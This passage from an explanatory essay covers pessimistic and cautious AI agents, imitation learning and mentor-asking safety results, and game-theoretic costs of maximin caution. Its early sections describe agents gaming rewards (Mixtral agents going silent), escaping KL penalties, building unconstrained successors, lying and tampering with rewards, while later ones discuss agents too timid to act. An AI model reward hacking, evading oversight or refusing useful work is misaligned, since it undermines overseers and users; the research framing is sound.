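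This agent's guarantee about reward has a rate. Among its first T steps, the number on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), at most. The safety guarantee no longer depends on how complicated the environment is. The agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects E, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit in the description of a disaster therefore doubles the L that the agent needs. Doubling L also doubles the proven limit on how often the agent will defer for safety, and it loosens the limit on lost reward by more than that.

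A single demonstration of E may not be enough to let the agent cause E itself, because "the second time E happens" is also a simple event without precedent, and so is the third. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent can't bring about the nth occurrence unless n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + C). If L is a thousand times the minimum for E, the mentors have to cause E at least 36 times first.

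The agent still isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the mentors must stay safe in situations that other policies have created, which is the difficulty in the coin example. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop it.

### Cautious imitation

An agent can also apply pessimism to its beliefs about the mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps a top set of models of its mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that the operator will flush the filters with probability 0.7 and drain them with probability 0.3, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator flushes with probability 0.4, drains with probability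 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3.

They tested this on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent and asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

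The same idea could repair the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model, which has learned to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that this penalty can fail in new situations when the reference is an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every model of the people being imitated, there is another that behaves identically until an unprecedented event E and then pursues maximum reward. Data from before E can't distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the second some probability. An agent can therefore switch to pursuing maximum reward for a limited penalty, and more training data raises that limit only if it makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated.

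The construction is the same as in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof but has the opposite effect. An unrefuted model gives a pessimist a reason to hold back, but it can allow an agent tied to a Bayesian imitator to act.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained agents based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a chat, with higher rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Each agent had one of two fixed budgets for departing from the original model. The smaller was roughly enough to adopt a behaviour that the original would show in one conversation out of 22,000. With the larger budget, agents learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and silence earned a middling score. A language model acting as judge preferred the original's teaching to theirs 89% of the time. With the smaller budget, agents were silent only part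 of the time, and the judge still preferred the original in 85% of comparisons.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that the people who produced the data would hardly ever show. The theory also requires the most rewarding behaviour to be generally simple. The experiment doesn't show this, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

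Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use the cautious imitator as the reference. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would, so anything the person would never do has probability zero and carries an infinite penalty. Nobody has found a practical way to train such an imitator on the scale of a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might miss a possibility that matters.

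### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid weighing world-models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they study an agent that faces a new input at every step and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and the agent tries to bring that chance close to the mentor's.

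In general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe without constant supervision. Suppose the inputs fall into many groups, and the right action in one group gives no clue to the right action in another. An agent that asks only occasionally has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but over a long run the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

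Plaut and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly safe in similar ones:

extra risk from copying the mentor's action in situation x′ when in situation x ≤ constant × distance between x and x′

Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a candidate drawn according to the weights. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. The candidates make mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small.

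As the run gets longer, both the extra chance of catastrophe and the share of steps spent asking go to zero, though they can do so very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the proven limit on requests for help in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants, that allows about 100,000 requests in a million steps when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10, which would save the mentor little work.

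The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent with a mentor who has been in charge from the beginning, so an agent that wrecks the plant no longer meets the standard. The paper also explains why the agent needs some help. If one untried action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward, an agent with no other information can't tell which is which. Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that, with a finite number of states and hypotheses, an agent can approach the best possible reward even if its mentor only sometimes takes the best action, as long as the mentor always acts safely.

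An agent without a mentor might still have the option of doing nothing. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that can abstain and learns only where it can be sure a mistake won't be catastrophic. An agent that instead always explores on its first step can have an infinite expected loss.

### An adversary that builds the world-model

Listing and weighing every world-model is out of the question for a large neural network. In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests training a single bad model directly:

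1. The agent acts in the world and collects observations and rewards.
2. A second learning process, the adversary, trains a world-model on this record. The model must fit the record almost as well as the best available model does, but within that limit it should predict low rewards for the agent.
3. The agent trains inside the adversary's model and then goes back to the world.

The agent becomes more pessimistic as the adversary is allowed to fit the record less closely, so this leeway has the same role as β. Xu and colleagues trained their pessimistic reward model through a similar contest.

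Cohen uses lying to show what the method might achieve. Suppose the designers supply a record in which lies always earn the lowest reward. The most likely explanation may be that people punish the lies they notice, and an ordinary agent could conclude that a subtle lie would earn a higher reward. But the record also fits a model in which every lie earns the lowest reward. The adversary selects that model, so an agent trained in it learns not to lie at all. In simulation, the agent can try lies that no human has ever faced and still receive the lowest reward.

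Cohen and Hutter had made a similar informal argument about agents that tamper with their own rewards. If an operator types in the agent's score, the record fits both a model that rewards the typed number and a model that rewards the operator's satisfaction. An agent that averages over the two models might seize the keyboard to find out which is right, but a pessimist that takes both seriously expects little reward from doing so, because the second model predicts that the operator would be unhappy.

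These arguments depend on the adversary finding a specific model that predicts low rewards. Cohen and Hutter's proof puts the rival model in the top set with high probability, but a training process may settle on another model that fits the record and predicts low rewards for different reasons. The post includes no experiment measuring how often this happens. The record must also contain no well-rewarded lies, since even one would count against the model in which every lie is punished.

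The adversary may also find a plausible disaster for every action, and then the agent can't act. Cohen's example is a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. More data would rule out some of these scenarios, and a penalty for complicated models would stop the adversary from using others. Cohen also proposes making the agent pessimistic about only certain questions. If an agent is still too timid to be useful, Cohen considers that a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one, which is true as long as nobody depends on the agent to act.

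## Why is assuming the worst free in zero-sum games and costly in others?

A partner in a joint project depends on the agent to act, so the agent's caution can leave both of them worse off. The size of the loss depends on what the partner wants. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and the other side plays well, the agent loses nothing by being cautious.

### The minimax theorem

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't. She loses 1 every time if Bob can look at her coin before he puts down his own, and wins 1 every time if she can look at his first.

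The advantage of going second disappears if the first player can randomise. Suppose Ann goes first but has to announce only the probability p that she will show heads. Bob's best reply is to show whichever side she shows less often, which gives her an expected payoff of −|2p − 1|. At p = 0.7 that is −0.4, and at p = 0.5 it is 0, the best she can do. If Bob has to announce first instead, he can hold Ann's expected payoff to 0 by tossing his coin.

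John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the order makes no difference in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

max over own policies of (min over the opponent's policies of own expected payoff) = min over the opponent's policies of (max over own policies of own expected payoff)

The left side is the player's security level. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to when the player replies as well as possible. Both equal v, the value of the game.

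It follows that two maximin strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Ann's strategy guarantees her at least v and Bob's prevents her from getting more, so neither can gain by switching. The reverse is also true, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. If Ann got less than v in some equilibrium, she could gain by switching to her maximin strategy, and if she got more, Bob could gain by switching to his. Every equilibrium therefore consists of maximin strategies and gives Ann exactly v.

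An Alignment Forum post, *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, makes the argument from one player's point of view. Ann assumes that Bob will correctly predict whatever strategy she picks and reply well. She can't expect more than v from any strategy, since Bob could always play his own maximin strategy. Her maximin strategy gets her at least v, so no other strategy is better. The argument fails if the game has more than two players or isn't zero-sum, because then there may be nobody trying to minimise Ann's payoff.

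Caution can reduce a player's winnings against a weak opponent. If Bob shows heads 70% of the time out of habit, Ann can win an average of 0.4 per round by always showing heads, but her average is zero if she tosses her coin. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, also discussed examples that they believed cast doubt on the usual advice to play maximin strategies in zero-sum games that unfold over several moves.

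### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, an agent that follows the maximin rule hunts hare, because its worst payoff is 3 with hare and 0 with stag. Two such agents get 3 each, though they would get 4 each if both hunted stag. Both outcomes are equilibria, since each hunter does best to match the other's choice.

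In matching pennies, Bob's best reply to Ann's strategy is the worst one for her, so when she assumes the worst, she prepares for what a competent opponent will do. In the stag hunt, a partner who knows that the agent is hunting stag does best to join in, because leaving the agent to hunt alone would lower the partner's payoff by 1. The maximin rule therefore protects the agent from a reply that such a partner has no reason to make.

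The partner may not know what the agent will do, though, so some doubt is reasonable. Suppose the agent believes that its partner will hunt stag with probability p, and uses the weighted formula with a degree of pessimism γ. Hunting stag is then worth γ × 0 + (1 − γ) × 4p, and hunting hare is worth 3. The agent hunts stag if

p ≥ 3 / (4(1 − γ))

| Degree of pessimism γ | Lowest belief p at which the agent hunts stag |
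|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| above 0.25 | none |

At γ = 0.2, an agent that is 90% sure of its partner still hunts hare, which gives up 0.6 in expected payoff. At γ = 0.3, the agent values the stag at only 2.8, less than the hare, even when its estimate is p = 1. How serious this is depends on what γ stands for. A long record of successful hunts should raise p, and it should also lower γ if γ measures the agent's lack of confidence in its estimate. But if the designers have fixed γ at 0.3, the agent will keep hunting hare however long the record is.

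The limit of 0.25 comes from the payoffs. If cooperation yields R when it works and 0 when it fails, and the safe option yields h, the agent can cooperate only if γ is at most 1 − h/R. For the two water plants, where splitting the load yields 10 and working alone yields 4, the limit is 0.6. An agent that is sure of its partner therefore turns down a joint project only if the gain over working alone is less than γ times the project's payoff. An agent that doubts its partner turns down more projects.

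Even a partner with no pessimism will hunt hare if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the agent is too cautious to hunt stag. The agent's worst case, in which the partner hunts hare, then happens because the partner expected the agent to be cautious.

### The prisoner's dilemma and reputation

Players can fail to cooperate even when they are not pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so its worst payoff and its expected payoff are both higher by 1. Defection therefore also scores 1 higher in the weighted formula, at every γ and every p. Two agents that maximise expected payoff get 1 each, just as two pessimists do. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the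 minimax principle*, observed that players can do better than maximin in such games, but that this takes restraint and cooperation.

People often cooperate in dilemmas like this one because others will hear about it if they don't. Pessimism can remove that motive. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, analyse a population whose members each play twice, first when young with an old partner and later when old with a young one. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner gets a bad record, which its next partner sees.

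A share π of the agents are honest, meaning they cooperate with anyone whose record is clean. The others are strategic. They get 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection and b > 1 from exploiting a cooperator. They lose ℓ when exploited, where ℓ is spread evenly across agents between 0 and 1. A strategic agent always defects when old, because it has no future to protect. When young, it may cooperate to gain the trust of its next partner, whom it plans to exploit.

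Suppose b is 1.5 and half the agents are honest. In the only equilibrium, every strategic young agent cooperates with a partner with a clean record. The table gives the total payoff over both meetings for a young agent with ℓ = 0.1.

| | Old partner is honest | Old partner is strategic | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | −0.1 + 1.5 = 1.4 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
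| Defect | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that follows the maximin rule defects, giving up 0.45 in expected payoff to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Li and Lukyanov proved that the rule makes every strategic young agent defect if the possible loss is above zero, whatever the temptation b and the share of honest agents. Defecting gives an agent a bad record only if its partner is honest, because defecting against another defector isn't recorded. But the worst case for both actions is a strategic partner, so an agent that considers only the worst case ignores the risk to its record. Strategic agents would also defect if every bad record were erased before the next meeting.

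That result is for full maximin, but milder pessimism also reduces cooperation. In the same example, the weighted formula with γ = 0.2 gives an equilibrium in which only strategic agents with a loss below about 0.54 cooperate when young. At γ = 0.5 the cutoff falls to about 0.18. Part of the fall is indirect, because a clean record is worth less when fewer young agents cooperate with those who have one.

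The model is deliberately simple. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot start with small risks and take larger ones as trust grows.

### The case for maximin

The defence of maximin begins with a weakness of equilibrium, which is that an equilibrium strategy may earn its expected payoff only if the other player also sticks to the equilibrium. Robert Aumann used this game to make the point:

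| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time and expect to get 3. If the column player always chooses Right instead, a row player who still mixes evenly expects only 2. The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 3 by choosing Top three-quarters of the time, and the column player can do the same by choosing Left a quarter of the time.

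Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such cases. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, quote this remark and report that John Harsanyi also defended maximin in games of this kind, and that Aumann and Maschler leaned towards this view. They add that a maximin strategy is easier to find than an equilibrium. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs and, in a two-player game, can compute the strategy efficiently. Finding an equilibrium also requires knowing the partner's payoffs, and no efficient method is known for general-sum games.

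In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) recommends maximin for software agents because other programs may crash or behave irrationally. He proved that Aumann's example is typical of a large class of two-player games with two actions each. If no action is dominated, no two actions ever tie, and a player's maximin strategy involves randomising, that strategy guarantees the same expected payoff as the player would get in some Nash equilibrium.

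A maximin strategy can guarantee an agent as much as it would get in an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be a bad one. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, two agents each send a message over one of two lines. If the fast line is worth 10 to an agent using it alone, the slow line is worth 8, and sharing a line halves its value, an agent that chooses the fast line with probability 4/9 guarantees itself an expected payoff of about 6.7. It would get the same in the equilibrium where both agents randomise. But the game has two other equilibria, in which the agents take different lines and get 10 and 8, so both do better than the maximin guarantee.

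Tennenholtz extends the comparison to larger games by dividing the lowest equilibrium payoff by the guarantee. In the stag hunt, hunting hare guarantees 3, which is also the lowest equilibrium payoff, so the ratio is 1, the best possible. The measure doesn't count the payoff a player loses by missing the better equilibrium.

The guarantee can still be valuable if others have little power to do harm. When many agents share two communication lines, and the slower line is at least half as fast as the other, a cautious agent can guarantee itself at least eight-ninths of its equilibrium payoff. Other agents can't crowd both lines at once, since every message sent over one leaves more room on the other. But in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, the guarantee may be as low as 37% of the equilibrium payoff.

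### What cautious players actually earn

An agent that follows the maximin rule may get more than its security level, which is only a guaranteed minimum. In another of Tennenholtz's games, one action yields 100 or 40, depending on what the partner does, and the other yields 60 or 50. The maximin rule selects the second action, which guarantees 50, while the equilibrium payoff is 52. But if the partner plays its equilibrium strategy, the second action also yields 52 on average.

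Hargreaves Heap and Seven therefore compare what two maximin players actually earn with what two equilibrium players earn. No equilibrium pays a player less than its security level, because the player could always switch to its maximin strategy. Two maximin players can nevertheless do better than two equilibrium players. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples, both players have the same three actions and face the same payoffs, so one number per cell is enough:

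| Player's own action | Other player chooses X | Other player chooses Y | Other player chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If the players don't randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Y, which gives them 5 each. The worst payoffs for X, Y and Z are 1, 3 and 4, so two maximin players both choose Z and get 6 each. A maximin player even gets more than an equilibrium player when the two meet, 4 against 3.

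In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, maximin can't give both players more than every equilibrium does. Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that this holds whenever both players have only two actions. Maximin can give both players more once one of them has a third action.

A count of all 60,480 symmetric three-action games in which a player strictly ranks all nine outcomes shows how common each result is. Of these games, 56,000 have at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

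| Equilibria without randomising | Both players do better under maximin than in every equilibrium | Both players do better in some equilibrium than under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.9% of games | 23.4% of games |
| Two | 0.9% | 70.2% |
| Three | 0% | 75.7% |

In the remaining 73% of games with one equilibrium, the two rules lead to the same outcome. Hargreaves Heap and Seven rightly conclude that neither rule is always better, but in games with one equilibrium where the outcomes differ, the equilibrium is better about six times as often as caution. The count gives every possible ranking equal weight, so it doesn't show how often caution works better in the situations agents actually meet.

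The figures for two and three equilibria also hold only if the players settle on the good one. If two hunters choose between stag and hare at random, they average 2.5 each, less than the 3 either could have guaranteed by choosing hare.

Whether mutual caution helps or hurts depends on how each player's cautious action affects the other, which can't be inferred from a player's own incentives. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct two games in which any given strategy has the same best reply in both. Both games have the same equilibrium, which gives each player 5.25, and the same maximin action, which guarantees 4. Two maximin players do better than the equilibrium in one game, getting 6 each, and worse in the other, getting 5 each. The games differ only in an amount added to each player's payoff. That amount depends only on the other player's action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

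## When does pessimism make cooperation easier?

The fear of being let down can make people do more. If a household suspects its neighbours won't stack sandbags before a flood, it has a reason to stack more of its own, which also helps the neighbours. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who fears the other will go after hare does best to go after hare too.

More effort by one player raises the other's return on effort in the stag hunt and lowers it when they are stacking sandbags. The players' actions are therefore strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey (2002) showed that uncertainty about other people's play has opposite effects on players' actions in the two cases.

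If each player benefits when the others do more, a pessimist plans for the case where they do little. It then does less itself if actions are complements, because its own effort is worth less when the others do little, and more if actions are substitutes, because its effort is worth more. Both effects reverse if the others' actions hurt the player, because the worst case is then that they do a lot.

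Players who consider only their own payoffs usually do too little of what helps others and too much of what hurts them. Pessimism tends to make this worse with complements and, in moderation, better with substitutes:

| | Others' actions help the player | Others' actions hurt the player |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Pessimists do less of a good thing (stag hunt) | Pessimists do more of a bad thing (arms race) |
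| Substitutes | Pessimists do more of a good thing (sandbags) | Pessimists do less of a bad thing (overfishing) |

Kelsey and Eichberger (2014), in *Optimism and pessimism in games*, extended the analysis to players who respond to ambiguity with optimism.

### Paying for a shared reservoir

Suppose two water plants are building an emergency reservoir that both can use. Each contributes between 0 and 1 units of capacity, at a cost of 1 per unit. A reservoir of size G is worth 2G − G²/2 to each plant, so a little extra capacity is worth 2 − G per unit to each. A plant that maximizes only its own payoff stops adding capacity when G reaches 1. Their combined payoff is highest at G = 1.5, because both plants benefit from every unit.

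If each plant is sure what the other will contribute, any split that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, including one where a single plant contributes everything. If both plants instead have a degree of pessimism γ, each gives weight γ to its worst case, in which the other contributes nothing. A plant that expects the other to contribute y then acts as if the other will contribute only (1 − γ)y, and contributes the remaining 1 − (1 − γ)y itself. When both plants' estimates are correct, each contributes 1/(2 − γ).

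| Degree of pessimism γ | Contribution per plant | Payoff per plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal split) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any γ above 0 rules out the unequal splits, so neither plant can leave the whole cost to the other. More generally, Eichberger and colleagues proved that enough ambiguity leaves only one equilibrium in a large class of two-player games. Pessimism also makes the reservoir bigger, which raises both payoffs until γ reaches two thirds. Above that, the plants build too much. At γ = 1, each builds as if it were alone, and they end up no better off than two plants without pessimism that split the cost equally.

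This agrees with Eichberger and Kelsey's conclusion that more uncertainty raises voluntary donations to a public good and can reduce free-riding. Each plant contributes more because it isn't sure that the other will contribute, not because it trusts the other.

### Firms and their customers

Economists distinguish two basic forms of competition between a few firms. In Cournot competition, the firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In Bertrand competition, they choose their prices. Quantities are usually strategic substitutes, because a firm gains less from extra output when its rival's output has pushed the price down. Prices are usually strategic complements, because a firm can charge more when its rival does.

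Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 0.1, and the price is 1 minus their total output but never below zero. In a firm's worst case, its rival floods the market and the price is zero. A firm that produces q and expects its rival to produce r then values its plan at

V = (1 − γ) × (1 − q − r) × q − 0.1 × q

Each firm therefore chooses the same q as an ordinary profit maximiser with a unit cost of 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 0.125 when γ = 0.2.

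| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| Price | 0.400 | 0.417 |
| Profit per firm | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.180 | 0.170 |

Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by about twice as much as the two firms together gain, so this "cooperation" does harm overall. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that pessimism might explain why some industries produce less than the standard theory predicts even though nobody has found clear evidence of collusion.

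In price competition, the effect on the firms reverses. Suppose a firm that charges p sells 1 − p + r/2 units when its rival charges r. Its worst case is then a rival that charges nothing. Because the firms guard against being undercut, raising γ from 0 to 0.2 lowers each firm's profit from 0.401 to 0.386 and its price from 0.733 to 0.688, which benefits customers.

Even when two Cournot firms both gain from pessimism, each would rather be the less pessimistic one. If one firm has γ = 0 and the other has γ = 0.2, the first produces more and earns 0.095, while the second produces less and earns 0.087. Firms choosing between these two values therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose 0 and earn 0.090. Eichberger and colleagues found that in both forms of competition an owner does best to hand decisions to a manager more optimistic than the owner. The same incentive would apply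 to a company choosing how pessimistic to make its software agent, so mutual pessimism may not last even where it raises both firms' profits.

### A laboratory test

In one experiment, 181 students in Delhi and Exeter played two games with strategic complements and two with strategic substitutes. Each player had three actions, and the experimenters paid everyone for one game picked at random. In every game, the action that the theory predicts for an ambiguity-averse player also had a guaranteed payoff.

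| Share choosing the predicted action | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Row players | 69% on average | 54% and 65% |
| Column players | 83% and 93% | 74% and 63% |

The column players' high figures for complements are weak evidence for the theory, because ordinary equilibrium theory predicts the same action for them. The other figures support the theory, since most players avoided equilibrium actions that relied on the other player. But a preference for guaranteed payoffs alone would produce the same pattern, and the experimenters acknowledge that they didn't control for risk aversion.

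The experiment also did not show that pessimism helps people cooperate. In both games with substitutes, both players earned less from the cautious outcome than they would have from an ordinary equilibrium. Caution can move players in a helpful direction but too far, as with the oversized reservoir.

The students also bet on an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 were marked X and the rest were Y or Z in unknown proportions. When every ball had a prize of 100, 73% bet on X, the only ball with known odds, but when the prize for X fell to 95, 74% bet on Y or Z. Most therefore wouldn't give up even 5% of the prize to avoid unknown odds. Those who played safe in the games were, if anything, slightly less likely to bet on X. The experimenters concluded that people find other people's choices more ambiguous than a random draw. A designer who wants an agent to be wary of untested filters but willing to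 rely on a neighbour would want the opposite pattern.

### Choosing what players find out

Players' uncertainty about one another depends partly on what they can observe. In *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players* (Koessler and Pahlke, 2025), a designer decides which statistics about past play each player sees. For instance, the designer might reveal how often at least three people volunteered, but not who volunteered or how many did each time.

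Koessler and Pahlke study maxmin self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's ambiguity set contains every behaviour by the others that would produce the statistics the player has seen, and the player applies the maximin rule to that set. In equilibrium, the players' resulting behaviour produces exactly those statistics, so no player sees anything that would change their mind. If the statistics fully reveal how the others behave, this is a Nash equilibrium.

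The two water plants show how a designer could use this. Suppose each plant learns only whether the other contributed at least 0.25 to the reservoir. If so, a plant following the maximin rule assumes the other contributed exactly 0.25 and adds 0.75. Both plants therefore contribute 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which is the best outcome for the pair. They would contribute only 1 in total with full information, and 2 with no information. Koessler and Pahlke likewise found that a designer usually does better with partial feedback than with full feedback or none.

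Vaguer feedback provably raises contributions to a public good when contributions are substitutes and lowers them when they are complements, in line with Eichberger and Kelsey's result. In games where people decide whether to volunteer for a costly task, suitable feedback can produce more volunteers than any Nash equilibrium. When one volunteer is enough, it can ensure that one particular person volunteers and no one else does, which avoids the usual problem of everyone waiting for someone else. In Cournot competition, suitable feedback can lead firms to produce as little as a cartel would.

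The gains disappear if the players learn too much. A plant that discovered the other was contributing 0.75 would cut its own contribution to 0.25, raising its payoff from 1.125 to 1.25. The players also have to be pessimistic enough. Koessler and Pahlke let players put some weight on the best case too, and found that coarse feedback couldn't raise contributions above the Nash level if the weight on the worst case was low.

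### Preparing for small surprises

Another approach is to expect the others to play their part but allow for limited departures. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, define a strategically robust equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's own strategy is the best preparation for the worst play within distance ε of what the others are expected to do:

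own strategy = the p that maximises (min over others' play within ε of their equilibrium play of own expected payoff)

The distance measures how much probability would have to move between actions, and how far. In the simplest version, called total variation distance, all actions are equally far apart. If ε is 0.1, a player who expects its partner to cooperate for certain prepares for a 10% chance that it won't. At ε = 0 the definition gives a Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 1 it gives maximin strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game these are the same, so ε makes no difference.

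Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. A collision at full speed lowers the car's payoff by 50 and the family's by 100.

| ε | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | Car keeps its speed and family waits, or car stops and family crosses |
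| 0.03 to 0.11 | Car slows and family waits, or car stops and family crosses |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Car slows and family waits |
| 0.66 and above | Car stops and family waits |

A little robustness is enough to make the car slow down when passing people who might step out. Slowing down lowers its payoff only slightly if they wait and is much less dangerous if they don't. Once about 3% of pedestrians cross unexpectedly, slowing down also gives the car a higher average payoff than keeping its speed. Too much robustness produces a deadlock in which the car stays stopped and the family still won't cross.

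In some games robustness raises both players' payoffs, an effect that Lanzetti and colleagues call "coordination via robustification". One example is an inspection game between a worker and an employer. The worker gets 5 for working, 10 for shirking unnoticed and 0 for being caught. The employer's payoffs are as follows:

| Employer's payoff | Inspects | Doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | −5 | −10 |
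| Worker works | 0 | 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the worker works half the time and the employer inspects half the time, which gives them average payoffs of 5 and −2.5. At ε = 0.25, the worker prepares for more inspections than the employer makes, so the worker works 75% of the time while the employer inspects only 25% of the time. Their payoffs rise to about 5.6 and 0.6. As ε approaches 0.5, the worker almost always works, the employer hardly ever inspects, and both payoffs approach 5. Just above 0.5, the employer is so worried about shirking that it inspects every time, and its payoff drops to 0.

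The free-rider game is a small version of the reservoir problem. Two players each get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and each player who contributes loses 0.4. In the randomised Nash equilibrium, each contributes 60% of the time and gets 0.6 on average. At ε = 0.2, each contributes 80% of the time and gets 0.64. At ε = 0.4, both always contribute, which is wasteful, and each gets 0.6 again. The game also has equilibria in which only one player contributes and gets 0.6 while the other gets 1, a higher total than robustness produces at any ε.

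Lanzetti and colleagues found the same effect among four Cournot firms selling in three markets, where robustness made every firm produce less and earn more. With two firms, they show that robustness is equivalent to a higher unit cost. In the earlier example, ε = 0.025 would raise each firm's effective cost to 0.125, as γ = 0.2 did.

Contributions in the free-rider game and quantities in the Cournot game are strategic substitutes, so we would expect these gains from Eichberger and Kelsey's result. The stag hunt is a better test because its actions are strategic complements. If the partner's equilibrium strategy is to hunt stag for certain, a robust hunter prepares for the partner to hunt hare with probability ε. This lowers the value of hunting stag by as much as pessimism of degree γ = ε would, so joint stag hunting is an equilibrium only up to the same limit, ε = 0.25. Joint hare hunting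 is an equilibrium at every ε, and above 0.25 it is the only one. Robustness therefore can't improve on joint stag hunting in this game, and too much of it removes that equilibrium and lowers each hunter's payoff by 1.

The stag hunt also gives a reason to be careful with gains measured in randomised equilibria. In its randomised equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 0.75 + ε, and raising ε from 0 to 0.1 lifts the average payoff from 3 to 3.34. The probability rises only because a robust hunter needs more assurance before it will hunt stag, so the higher payoff is not evidence of better coordination. Two hunters who each start out 80% confident that the other will hunt stag would both hunt stag at ε = 0 and both hunt hare at ε = 0.1.

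### Ruling out self-harm

In the stag hunt, a partner who abandons the stag also hurts itself. Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes a form of caution that ignores such threats. The players consider possible agreements, each of which assigns everyone a strategy. A player's worst case under an agreement is the lowest payoff it could get by keeping to it while each of the others either keeps to it too or departs from it in a way that would benefit that other player:

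worst case for player i = min over (others keeping to the agreement or departing profitably) of i's expected payoff

An agreement satisfies the optimin criterion if no other agreement improves one player's worst case without making another's worse. If the players had to prepare for every possible departure from the agreement, profitable or not, the criterion would give ordinary maximin strategies.

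An agreement to hunt stag has a worst case of 4 for each hunter, because neither can gain by leaving. An agreement to hunt hare has a worst case of only 3, so optimin selects the stag. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a partner can gain by defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, an agreement to cooperate has a worst case of 0 and an agreement to defect has a worst case of 1, so optimin does not select cooperation.

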